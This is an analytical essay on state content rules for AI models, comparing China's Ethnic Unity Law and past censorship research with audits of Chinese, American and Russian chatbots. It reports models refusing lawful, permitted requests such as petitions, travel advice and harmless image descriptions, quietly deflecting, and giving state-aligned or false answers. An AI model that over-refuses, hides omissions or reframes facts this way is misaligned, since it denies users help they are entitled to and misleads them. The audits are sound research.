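Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) notes that the Regional Ethnic Autonomy Law of 1984 provided for education in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism, while the new law omits the warning. The older law is still in force, and Article 8 of the new one promises to uphold regional autonomy, so on paper a Tibetan school has legal support for teaching in either Tibetan or Mandarin. In practice, policy seems to be moving toward Mandarin. When officials in Inner Mongolia increased teaching in Mandarin in 2020, parents protested and kept children at home, and a purge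 of ethnic Mongolian officials followed.

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for the law's repeal, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), and eight UN experts consider several of its provisions ambiguous and open to misuse. Chinese Human Rights Defenders also cites a report that authorities in one Tibetan city detained 97 people in 2025 for livestreaming in Tibetan. If the report is accurate, officials were treating everyday use of the language as a threat before the law existed.

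The rule for parents is the most unusual. Nye (2026), in *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation*, reads it as making parents punishable for teaching unapproved history or religion at home. Article 20 sets no penalty, so this reading relies on Article 58, a general clause against anyone who breaks the law's rules and undermines ethnic unity. The reading is possible because the law never defines which ideas harm unity. If officials adopt it, they will be acting against parents, the group that kept German identity alive in Ohio after the schools stopped teaching in German.

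Article 31 mentions artificial intelligence, but only as one of the technologies the state supports for exchanges between ethnic groups. Its duty to delete and report covers what users post, which doesn't obviously include a chatbot's private reply. The law matters more because it adds detail to the ban on undermining "national unity" in China's rules for AI models. Article 15 forbids anyone to obstruct the learning of Mandarin, which gives a cautious company one more reason to refuse to help with a petition for more hours of Tibetan. The petitioner could answer that the same article protects the study of her language and that Article 59 penalizes refusing a service because of ethnicity. The promised support for digitizing minority languages could also give developers more Tibetan text to train on. But Language Log's *Language policy at the Chinese National People's Congress (NPC)* (2026)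 quotes the view that this money is meant to save languages from being forgotten, not to support their daily use.

### How far a model resembles a school

A chatbot, like a school, tends to answer in the standard form of a language even when the user writes in dialect, and it gives people a reason to use that form. If the retired farmer gets a clearer explanation of his pension in the standard language than in his own, he will probably switch, for the same reason that Breton parents did. His letters to the pension office will then be in the standard language too, and such text may help train later models. A state that supplies approved training text does something close to what French education officials did with textbooks.

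But casual use of a chatbot seems unlikely to have effects as large as those of compulsory schooling, if only because it is voluntary. French and American children had to spend years in classrooms, and a school could punish them or withhold a diploma. An adult who dislikes a model's answer can stop using it, and may have another model to turn to.

A model also removes one of the best practical arguments for a single language. A teacher with thirty pupils can't teach in five languages at once, but a model can answer each pupil in their own. It can translate the farmer's form too, which would shift the burden Scott described back toward the state. How much this helps depends on how well models handle small languages.

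The studies of backlash are a poor guide to the effects of AI models, because they concern laws that everybody knew about. German-American parents saw German lessons stop, and they responded. A mother who doesn't notice that her chatbot has deflected her question won't feel insulted, but she also won't make up for what it left out.

Schools needed several generations to change how a region spoke, and no government can quickly restore Breton to a million speakers. A provider, by contrast, can change an AI model's hidden instruction in an afternoon and reverse the change just as fast.

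A state-approved AI model would resemble past language standardization much more closely if a ministry put it into classrooms or let it grade the civil service exam. A Tibetan-speaking pupil could not then choose to stop using it, and her marks would depend on writing the way it rewards.

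## What past state censorship did to dissent

Much modern censorship is harder to notice than a language law, so its history is a better guide to the effects of a chatbot that quietly withholds help. The most detailed evidence comes from China, where researchers have measured what censors remove, how many people look for that material, and how approved material changes students' views.

### Criticism and organizing on Chinese social media

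In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) argue that Chinese censors remove posts with collective-action potential, meaning any post that might bring people together outside the government's control, even if it praises the government. Many scholars had assumed that censors mainly removed criticism of the state.

To compare the two explanations, the researchers copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors read them, then went back to see which had disappeared. They covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and traced each surge in discussion to an event. In three cases linked to protest or collective anger, censors removed about 80 percent of the posts that took a side, whether they supported or criticized the government. In discussions of the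 one-child policy, official corruption and food prices, censors removed about 10 percent, again with little difference between support and criticism.

For example, censors left up a post that called one city's government shameless and greedy. They deleted another that praised the state's payments to people whose homes it had demolished, because the post concerned a bombing over demolitions. They also deleted a false rumor that salt protects against radiation, which was not political but had sent crowds to the shops. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, which censors always removed at a high rate.

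This method couldn't detect posts that software had blocked before they appeared. So in 2013 King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They wrote 1,200 posts, assigning the subject and the attitude to the government at random, and submitted them to 100 sites. Posts about a current protest were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Criticizing the government made no clear difference.

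Two of the four protests involved Tibetans or Uyghurs. But Chinese censors removed only 10 percent of the posts joking about an office with a 54-character Chinese name in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. The censors seem to have reacted more to the protest than to the minority.

Other scholars dispute how tolerant the censors were of criticism, and that finding is less firm than the one about protests. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, object that the government had invited public comment on some of the policies in the 2011 sample, so its tolerance may not extend to uninvited criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research that found the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Neither study by King and colleagues could count the posts that people were too frightened to write, and both date from before or early in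 Xi Jinping's rule.

### Why rulers leave some complaints standing

A central government depends on local officials, who have good reason to hide their failures. If hundreds of people complain online that a mayor takes bribes, the government can replace the mayor before anyone marches. King and colleagues think this does more to prevent unrest than making the news look cheerful. They also cite the political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who argues that authoritarian governments collapse when people stop bringing them grievances, a sign that people no longer expect the state to respond.

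When a parent posts a complaint that a school has no heating, officials learn where to send money, but other parents also learn that they aren't alone. A government that removes posts only once a protest is likely can keep most of the information while limiting contact between parents. However, it loses information about the grievances that people feel most strongly, because those are the ones that draw crowds.

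This tolerance has limited value for the people complaining. Parents may persuade the government to dismiss a bad headteacher, but they can't easily join with parents in other towns to change a national policy on which language schools teach in.

### Inconvenience and low demand

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, explains in her book *Censored* (2018) why censorship can work even when people could easily get around it. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) distinguishes three methods. Fear means punishing people for what they say. The Chinese government mostly reserves this for journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. Flooding buries it under other material, such as the estimated 448 million distracting posts that Chinese government workers write each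 year.

Most people experience friction and flooding, often without knowing it. In a survey of Chinese cities, only half of internet users knew about the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used a virtual private network (VPN) to get around it. Among those who knew they could get past the firewall but didn't, most said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and few mentioned fear. Roberts compares friction to a regressive tax, because richer and better-educated people can avoid it more easily.

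Making uncensored internet access free doesn't by itself lead people to read censored news, though. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a random group of those without a VPN free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Of the students who received only the free access, 53 percent activated it, compared with 86 percent of those who won a free subscription to a video service. Among the students who used the VPN actively, fewer than 5 percent regularly read foreign news.

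The researchers also encouraged some students to read blocked news sites. Newsletters about the sites had little effect, but paying students $2.50 for correct answers to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* worked. These students read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week while the payments lasted and kept reading for the remaining 14 months. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. Fear probably hadn't held the others back, since students knew that the service logged their browsing and most of its users still visited pornographic sites at least once.

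Reading uncensored news changed the students' beliefs. On a combined scale of knowledge, attitudes and plans, the median student with both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published study, reports that trust in the Chinese government fell by 21 percent. But the news spread slowly. If a student read about a sensitive event, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

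The students were among the best-educated people in the country, yet they mostly ignored a free alternative because they didn't know what they were missing. This weakens the argument that users can switch to another AI model, so a state-defined target silences nobody.

People look for alternatives when they suddenly lose something they use every day. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) reports that the block led millions of Chinese users to get VPNs, and that many who had shown no interest in politics then read banned political pages on Wikipedia or followed activists on Twitter. Switching off a popular chatbot might have a similar effect. But most users have no such reason to leave a chatbot that deflects political requests and still helps with homework.

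### What a new textbook changed

A state can add material as well as censor it. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape students' beliefs. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Because the provinces switched textbooks in different years, the study could compare students from the same province who had started school a year apart and used different books. It then subtracted the difference between the same two year groups in provinces that had not switched.

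Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general didn't change, which suggests the books had not simply made them more trusting in general. The changes were modest, around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary.

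The researchers also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who adopt a view because of the material, among those who would not otherwise hold it. The median across their questions was 8 percent. If 50 of 100 students would have held a view anyway, a rate of 8 percent means four of the other 50 adopt it because of the book. An earlier study estimated a rate of 3 to 8 percent for the American news channel Fox News.

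But the books did not significantly change students' sense of national identity or their cooperation with minorities, although the government wanted them to strengthen an identity that included all of China's ethnic groups. Support for environmental protection, another official aim, fell slightly.

The textbooks changed what students thought of their government, even at Peking University, which is relatively liberal, and among students who could read other views online. But these students had memorized their textbooks well enough to get in, so the books may have had less effect on everyone else.

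### Why a cautious company removes too much

Governments leave much of their censorship to companies. In China, the authorities can fine or close a website that fails to follow the censors' guidelines. Because such companies fear liability for what other people write, they also remove lawful speech, which is known as collateral censorship.

Suppose a website has 1,000 posts that mention a school protest, and 20 of them break the law. Each post earns $1 from advertising, and paying someone to read it costs $3. The fine for leaving up a banned post is $5,000.

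| What the site does | Fine only for banned posts left up | Additional $5 fine for each lawful post removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves up all 1,000 | loses $99,000 | loses $99,000 |
| Reads all 1,000 and removes the 20 | loses $2,020 | loses $2,020 |
| Removes all 1,000 unread | loses nothing | loses $4,900 |

If the government fines a site only for leaving banned posts up, the site does best to delete 980 lawful posts along with the 20 banned ones. It loses very little, because the harm falls on the people who wrote the lawful posts or would have read them. A smaller fine wouldn't make the site more careful. Below $50 per banned post, it would do best to leave all 1,000 posts up. Reading each post is worthwhile for the site only if wrongful removals also hurt the site or if reading becomes much cheaper.

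Minorities are likely to lose more, because a site earns less advertising money from a post in Tibetan, which has fewer readers, and has to hire someone who reads Tibetan to check it.

The 2013 experiment found signs of this caution. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. It held 40 percent of all the posts submitted, and 63 percent of those never appeared. Review therefore blocked about a quarter of all the posts, though half of the posts concerned protests or borderline cases, so the share for ordinary posts may be lower. The software relied on keywords and worked badly. It held many posts that praised the government's fight against corruption, apparently because they contained the word "corruption". "Xinjiang" and "Dalai Lama" were also among the words most typical of held posts, so people writing about everyday life in minority regions probably faced more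 delays.

Government-run sites held back far more posts than private ones. King and colleagues explain that an employee who misses a post about a protest can lose a government job, while private sites want more posts to attract users. This fits the example, where how much a site removes depends on the penalty for missing a banned post and the income from a lawful one.

Companies in democracies behave similarly. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven took it down.

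### Turkey's limits on Kurdish broadcasting

In China, censorship seems to have depended more on protest than on ethnicity, but Turkey restricted a minority language. A 1983 law effectively banned publishing in Kurdish, the first language of millions of citizens. Parliament repealed it in 1991, but broadcasting remained almost entirely in Turkish. In 2002, while seeking to join the European Union, Turkey agreed to allow programs in other languages its citizens traditionally spoke.

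The detailed rules of 2004 made this permission hard to use. Private television stations could broadcast in such languages for no more than 45 minutes a day and four hours a week. They could carry news, music and traditional culture for adults, but no children's programs or language lessons. Television programs also needed Turkish subtitles or a translation, which made live discussion very hard. The first private stations to broadcast in Kurdish under these rules did not get permission until 2006.

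This was friction in Roberts's sense, applied to a whole language regardless of what people said in it. A cartoon in Kurdish is unlikely to prompt collective action, but it helps parents pass the language on. Turkey had a real security problem, because the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, had fought the state since 1984. But a law against incitement can cover calls to violence in any language. The limits on lawful stations also left more of the audience to satellite channels from abroad, some of them sympathetic to the PKK.

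Turkey started a state-run Kurdish channel in 2009 and lifted the time limits on private stations' Kurdish broadcasts later that year. After the failed coup of July 2016, however, the government used emergency powers to close many media outlets, including Zarok TV, which showed children's cartoons in Kurdish. The government let Zarok TV reopen within months.

### Section 28 in Britain

A democracy with independent courts can produce similar caution. In 1988 the British Parliament passed Section 28 of the Local Government Act, which said local authorities must not "intentionally promote homosexuality" or promote teaching in state schools that it was acceptable as a "pretended family relationship". Supporters argued that parents and voters, not activists on local councils, should decide what children learned about sex. Public opinion was on their side, since about three-quarters of Britons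 then thought homosexual relations were always or mostly wrong.

The law applied to local authorities and not directly to teachers. Official guidance stated that it did not prevent objective discussion in class or the counseling of pupils, and no court convicted anyone under it. But nobody could be sure what "promote" meant. A teacher who comforted a gay pupil risked a complaint and perhaps their career, but risked nothing by changing the subject. Websites delete lawful posts because they face the same one-sided penalty.

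Many teachers kept quiet under Section 28. *Playing It Safe* (1997), a survey of secondary schools by Nicola Douglas and colleagues, found that 82 percent of the teachers who responded knew of homophobic name-calling among pupils, but only 6 percent of the schools had a bullying policy that mentioned it. The survey had no comparison group without the law, and some teachers would have avoided the subject anyway in such a hostile climate. Still, many teachers told the researchers they were confused about what the law allowed.

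The law also mobilized its opponents. Thousands marched against it, and in 1989 campaigners founded Stonewall, which became Britain's best-known gay rights organization. They could organize because the ban was public and left them free to protest. Scotland repealed the law in 2000, and England and Wales followed in 2003, after their schools had worked under it for 15 years.

### Predictions for AI models

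If state rules for AI models follow the pattern of Chinese social media, models would probably help less with organizing than with expressing an opinion. A model might write the mother an angry essay about school policy but avoid planning how volunteers could gather signatures. Kimi's different answers about petitions in Canadian and Chinese cities are consistent with this. A sharper test would be to ask for help with a rally supporting the ministry. A model that restricts help with organizing in general would probably refuse, while one that mainly protects the government from criticism would probably help.

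AI models may restrict criticism more than social media did in 2011, since many of the questions that Chinese models must decline reportedly concern ideology and criticism of the Party. But nobody else sees an essay written in a private chat until the user publishes it, so a government worried mainly about crowds has less reason to block it.

Over-removal will probably be more common in models than it was on social media. Human censors corrected many of the software's mistakes in 2013, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds, usually without a person checking. Developers also can't know which town will protest next month, so they may have to restrict whole categories of requests in advance. China's limit on refusals gives companies a reason to be less cautious, but they may get around it by deflecting questions instead of refusing them.

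Rulers will probably also lose information. If a model talks the mother out of her petition, the ministry never receives it. Chat logs could partly replace such complaints, since Chinese providers have to keep records and even a refused request shows what someone wanted. But people will stop raising a subject if they expect a refusal or fear being reported. Officials who rely on the logs may then conclude that parents are satisfied with the school.

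## Tests of models built under state content rules

Researchers audit how models behave under rules like China's by sending the same set of prompts to one or more models and scoring the answers. Most of these audits concern Chinese models, which refuse political requests about China far more often than American models do. It is harder to show that the rules cause this difference.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

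Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models. Some questions concern events censored on Chinese social media. Others come from Human Rights Watch reports or from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government once blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

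When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

The results on accuracy are less one-sided. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct one. 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American models' range. BaiChuan may have made few errors partly because it refused so many of the difficult questions.

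Some of the wrong answers disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. A third described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That error may not be censorship, since models of that period often invented biographies, but a student who had never heard of Liu would be misinformed either way.

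DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered a filter. If so, this is the kind of excessive filtering to expect from a company that is penalized for missing banned content but not for refusing to help a tourist.

According to their supplement, Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, so the questions don't cover topics that have become sensitive since. Three of the four Chinese models also date from that year. The figures probably understate the censorship that users of the Chinese services faced, because the researchers connected through a programming interface. When they tried the services by hand, they also found that whole conversations were shut down and deleted.

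### Changing only the city

Liu and colleagues wrote requests that differ in one detail at a time, because a refusal rate alone doesn't show which detail led a model to refuse. They chose 18 topics, including pension reform, the minimum wage and rules for online speech, and wrote 12 versions of a request on each, or 216 in all. Each version asks for help organizing others or expressing an opinion, supports or opposes the government's policy, and concerns China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The pension requests, for example, mention Chengdu and Xi'an, Paris and Toulouse, or the fictional towns of Ashford and Northgate. All the organizing requests describe peaceful, lawful action, such as a petition, a boycott or a one-day strike.

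Four leading Chinese models refused 86 percent of the English-language requests about China, 24 percent of those about foreign democracies and 29 percent of those about invented places. The last two figures are close, so the high refusal rate for China comes from naming a city in China, not just from naming a city.

The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of the organizing requests and 33 percent of the opinion requests. They even refused 54 percent of requests to organize in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to write a supportive opinion. King and colleagues found the same pattern on Chinese social media.

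The models blocked criticism more often than the human censors had, though. They refused 42 percent of requests to write an opinion against a policy, and the rate for China alone is probably higher, because this figure averages the three kinds of place. In 2011 censors removed about 10 percent of posts on topics such as corruption and food prices. Posts and requests aren't directly comparable, but the accountant who opposes a pension reform might now have trouble getting help with a newspaper article as well as with a strike.

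Confusion between criticism and organizing doesn't explain these refusals. When the researchers asked the models only to classify the requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labeled 95 percent of the opinion requests as not about organizing. Doubao, made by ByteDance, refused even to classify most of the requests to organize in China.

The averages hide large differences between companies.

| | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Organizing minus opinion |
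|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 99% | 61% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 11% | −2 points |
| Kimi | 85% | 11% | 19 points |
| Qwen | 71% | 13% | 42 points |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 15 points |

DeepSeek refused nearly everything about Chinese politics, whether or not it involved organizing, so the social-media pattern holds for only three of the four companies. Most of the refusals about foreign democracies came from Doubao. All four companies work under the same national rules, so these differences seem to depend largely on how each company interprets them.

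The American models also refused some requests about China and almost none about anywhere else. Nearly all the requests they refused were for help organizing. These refusals may be meant to protect the user. Although the requests describe the action as lawful, a worker in Chengdu could lose her job or her freedom for a strike that French law protects. Changing only the city in a request therefore also changes the risk to the person asking. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same explanation.

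The study covers dissent more than minorities. None of the 18 topics concerns an ethnic group or its language, and none of the Chinese cities is in Tibet, Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia.

### The less certain results

Liu and colleagues tested Chinese and American models on 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and military coups, and 58 equally severe requests on other subjects, such as hacking. Most people would want a model to refuse to help plan a coup. The Chinese models refused 89 percent of the political requests and all of the others, while the American models refused 65 and 94 percent. The gap between the two countries was 18 percentage points larger for politics, but Liu and colleagues could not show that Chinese models as a group are stricter about politics in particular.

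To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, the researchers considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About 17 of those divisions gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05). The difference also disappeared without two lenient American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

The finding about organizing also has a weak point, because a model might be wary of any request to bring people together, even for a community event. The researchers checked this with 12 non-political requests, and the Chinese models refused the organizing versions 8 percentage points more often than the others. The effect for political requests was 19 points larger. This difference is significant in one statistical test, but not in a test that accounts for the sample having only four models (p = 0.26).

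The effect of organizing was about the same in Chinese, the language most people in China would use, as in English. But the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies was 18 points in Chinese, compared with 62 in English. The 86 and 24 percent figures therefore describe what an English-speaking user would see.

Part of the explanation is that the models deflected more often in Chinese, in 23 percent of answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. If deflections count as failures to help, the gap between places for requests in Chinese grows to 32 points. The study's scorers counted answers that only pointed to official channels as refusals, so the deflections in Chinese seem to be mostly hedged answers that gave part of the help requested. The mother with the petition might get a paragraph about her concerns and a reminder to respect the law,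 but no plan for collecting signatures.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, so testers can see what its answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the answers and found that open refusals were rare, but some material in the reasoning was missing from the answer, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilizing language. An earlier study had found far more refusals in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A refusal rate for "DeepSeek" therefore means little unless readers know which version the testers used and how they accessed it.

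### Pictures

People also ask chatbots to explain photographs, and a description can mislead without obviously leaving anything out. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defense and security think tank. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments and would welcome evidence of censorship, funded the work, but ASPI posted the models' responses on its website so that others can check them.

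ASPI describes a set of 200 images, of which 160 show sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and rallies for Uyghurs and Tibetans, and the other 40 are controls. The researchers asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each picture and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

They also ran two of the Chinese models on different companies' servers, which helps show where the restrictions are applied. Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive pictures when it ran on Alibaba's international cloud service, which is based in Singapore. On an American company's servers, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Alibaba's service returned error messages, which suggests a separate filter. Qwen wrote the refusals itself on the American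 servers, so those probably come from its weights.

GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave no answers about pictures of Uyghur protests or Party leaders when the researchers used Zhipu's own service. On American servers, it answered almost everything. A Uyghur student abroad could therefore get a description of a photograph from one provider and no answer from another, with no way to tell that both use the same model.

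Alibaba's filter also blocked some harmless pictures. Qwen answered only 85 percent of the control prompts, most of which were about protests unrelated to China, such as those by Indian farmers. It answered all of them on the American servers.

When the models did answer, the language of the question often changed the content. Asked in English about a picture of a march in support of the Dalai Lama, Qwen connected it to Tibetan autonomy and human rights. Asked in traditional Chinese, it described the picture briefly and then mostly affirmed that China's territory is inviolable. English was sometimes more restricted. Baidu's Ernie refused in English to describe a picture of senior officials whom Xi Jinping had removed, but discussed it fairly openly in traditional Chinese.

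ASPI's method may exaggerate how cautious the models are with ordinary users. The researchers began each test by telling the model its name and developer, and they write that this encouraged answers that complied with regulations. They also counted words such as "avoid" and "careful" as signs of moderation, and ChatGPT used these fairly often. ChatGPT also didn't identify the former Chinese president Hu Jintao, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules, so an omission that looks like political censorship can have another cause.

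A larger study from August 2026, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measures refusals separately from "state-aligned framing," meaning answers that advance the government's account, such as describing a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training center. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 responses from nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, including four successive versions of Qwen. They used 200 main pictures, altered versions of some pictures, and questions that named a subject without showing it.

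| Version | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Qwen's refusals fell by about half, while answers with the official framing became almost seven times as common. An audit that counted only refusals would make Qwen look more open. China's standard gives companies a motive to replace refusals with official framing, because an answer in the government's terms counts neither as a refusal nor as banned content.

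The trend in framing has a p-value of 0.083, the lowest possible with only four versions. Four versions can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those orders rise or fall steadily, so even a perfect trend would give 2/24, or 0.083, and miss the usual threshold. A more serious problem is that the newer versions differ in size and design. Their typical answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase.

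Across all tests, 13 percent of the Chinese models' responses had state-aligned framing, compared with 4 percent for the two non-Chinese models. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and its size depended on which AI system scored the responses. The evidence for an effect of language was stronger. Every model, including the two non-Chinese ones, used state-aligned framing more often when the question was in Chinese.

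State-aligned framing appeared in 36.5 percent of responses when a subject was named but not pictured, and in 9.8 percent when the same subject was pictured but not named. The lower rate may reflect failed recognition rather than a weaker tendency toward that framing, because a model that doesn't recognize a dissident's face can't apply the state's framing to that person.

Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals but much less on which used state-aligned framing. The main AI scorer missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

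### Audits of Russian models

There are fewer audits of Russian models, and most are smaller. They tested models released before Russia passed its AI law, so they can only show how those models behaved under the country's general speech laws.

In the largest test, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University analyzed about 156,000 answers in which 14 models described political figures, in up to six languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. Many of the refusals had identical wording, which suggests that a filter had replaced the model's own answer. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine. The researchers counted this deflection as a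 refusal.

Both models date from 2024. Some refusals may have occurred only because a model didn't know who the person was. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a policy aimed at Russian readers wouldn't explain.

Euronews (2026) reported on a much smaller test, in which the research project Policy Genome put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six chatbots, including Yandex's assistant Alice. One question was whether the Bucha massacre, in which Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians, had been staged. The researcher behind the test wrote in the Kyiv Independent that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused 86 percent of the questions in English. The European Union funded the research. With seven questions, 86 percent probably means six answers, so the contrast between the languages matters more than the exact figures.

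GigaChat seems less restricted when it runs without its provider's filter. *iva's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick test of an open-weight version of GigaChat 3 on 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia. In Russian, the model refused three and gave a pro-Russian answer to three. A Qwen model given 21 questions about China in Chinese refused two and favored the Communist Party in 19. Another AI model wrote the questions and scored the answers, so the results are only a rough indication.

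It fits what Russian developers have disclosed, though. In *GigaChat Family* (2025), GigaChat's developers write that their programming interface includes a "censorship filter". According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, companies prefer such filters because the authorities keep adding people to the list of "foreign agents" and declaring universities "undesirable", and a company can update a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. If most Russian restrictions are in filters, someone who runs an open-weight GigaChat at home escapes many of them, while someone who runs Qwen at home escapes fewer of the Chinese restrictions.

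Refusals can displease Russian officials. In May 2024 former president Dmitry Medvedev called YandexGPT a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions, according to a report on Nordot. In the same report, a member of Russia's Human Rights Council said children should be given one answer about what happened in Bucha, not two versions. The draft values test would push models toward a single answer, because it would compare their replies with reference answers. Russian models may then refuse less and repeat the official position more, as the newer Qwen models do in China.

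None of these audits used Tatar or any other regional language of Russia.

### Why the audits don't prove that regulation is the cause

Chinese and American models are subject to different laws, but Chinese developers also train their models on more text from China's censored internet, design them for different customers and make different technical choices. Because models are not randomly assigned to countries, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in regulation to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

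Pan and Xu tried to rule out some other explanations, including the influence of Chinese training text. They reasoned that if this text were responsible, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Refusals were somewhat more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This doesn't rule out the influence of training data, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. In Yang and colleagues' study of pictures, language mattered about as much as the model's origin.

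Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive topics, on which the Chinese search engine Baidu provides information. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there, so the Chinese models can't simply be less capable or more cautious on every topic. But censorship removes the most sensitive subjects from the text that developers collect. A model trained on that text would have the least information about those subjects, even if no regulator ever reviewed the model.

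*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found signs of such bias in every model it tested, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If so, a state would still have influenced the models, but through decades of internet censorship rather than its rules for AI.

Release dates also suggest that regulation may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused only 10 percent of their questions. The three later models refused between 32 and 60 percent. However, the comparison rests on a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

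The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause, but only of the difference in refusal rates. The two requests differ only in the place they name, so the place must cause that difference. The experiment can't show how the model came to treat China differently. A developer may have trained it to satisfy the regulator, or general safety training may have made it more likely to refuse requests about anything that resembles unrest.

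The American models in the same experiment show how hard it is to isolate the effect of regulation. Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 points in the Chinese models and by 23 points in the American ones, which don't need a Chinese regulator's approval. Some of the 39-point difference may come from training data rather than regulation, because the American models learned from less Chinese text. Models also refuse more requests about restrictive countries in general. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that they refused 34 percent of requests for material criticizing restrictive governments and 14 percent of those criticizing permissive ones.

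A company can also choose to avoid its own country's politics without being required to. Noels and colleagues found that Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, though no American law requires this. Chinese companies also differ from one another. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models portray political figures and found a division between Chinese models with an international focus and those with a domestic one. This suggests that a company's market matters too.

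ASPI's comparison of servers avoids many of these problems because the model stays the same. It shows that Alibaba's and Zhipu's services add restrictions to those in the models, but not who wanted them. Both services belong to providers based in Singapore, although ASPI could not tell whether Alibaba's ran on servers there or in China. The companies may have kept one filter for every market because that was simpler, in which case China's rules affected customers outside the mainland even though the rules don't cover them.

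Some of the best evidence about what causes the refusals comes from documents. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, in which it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. A regulator has reason to exaggerate its success, but China's national standard requires the same kind of filtering. It is therefore reasonable to think that regulation explains a good part of the refusals, though no audit has measured how much.

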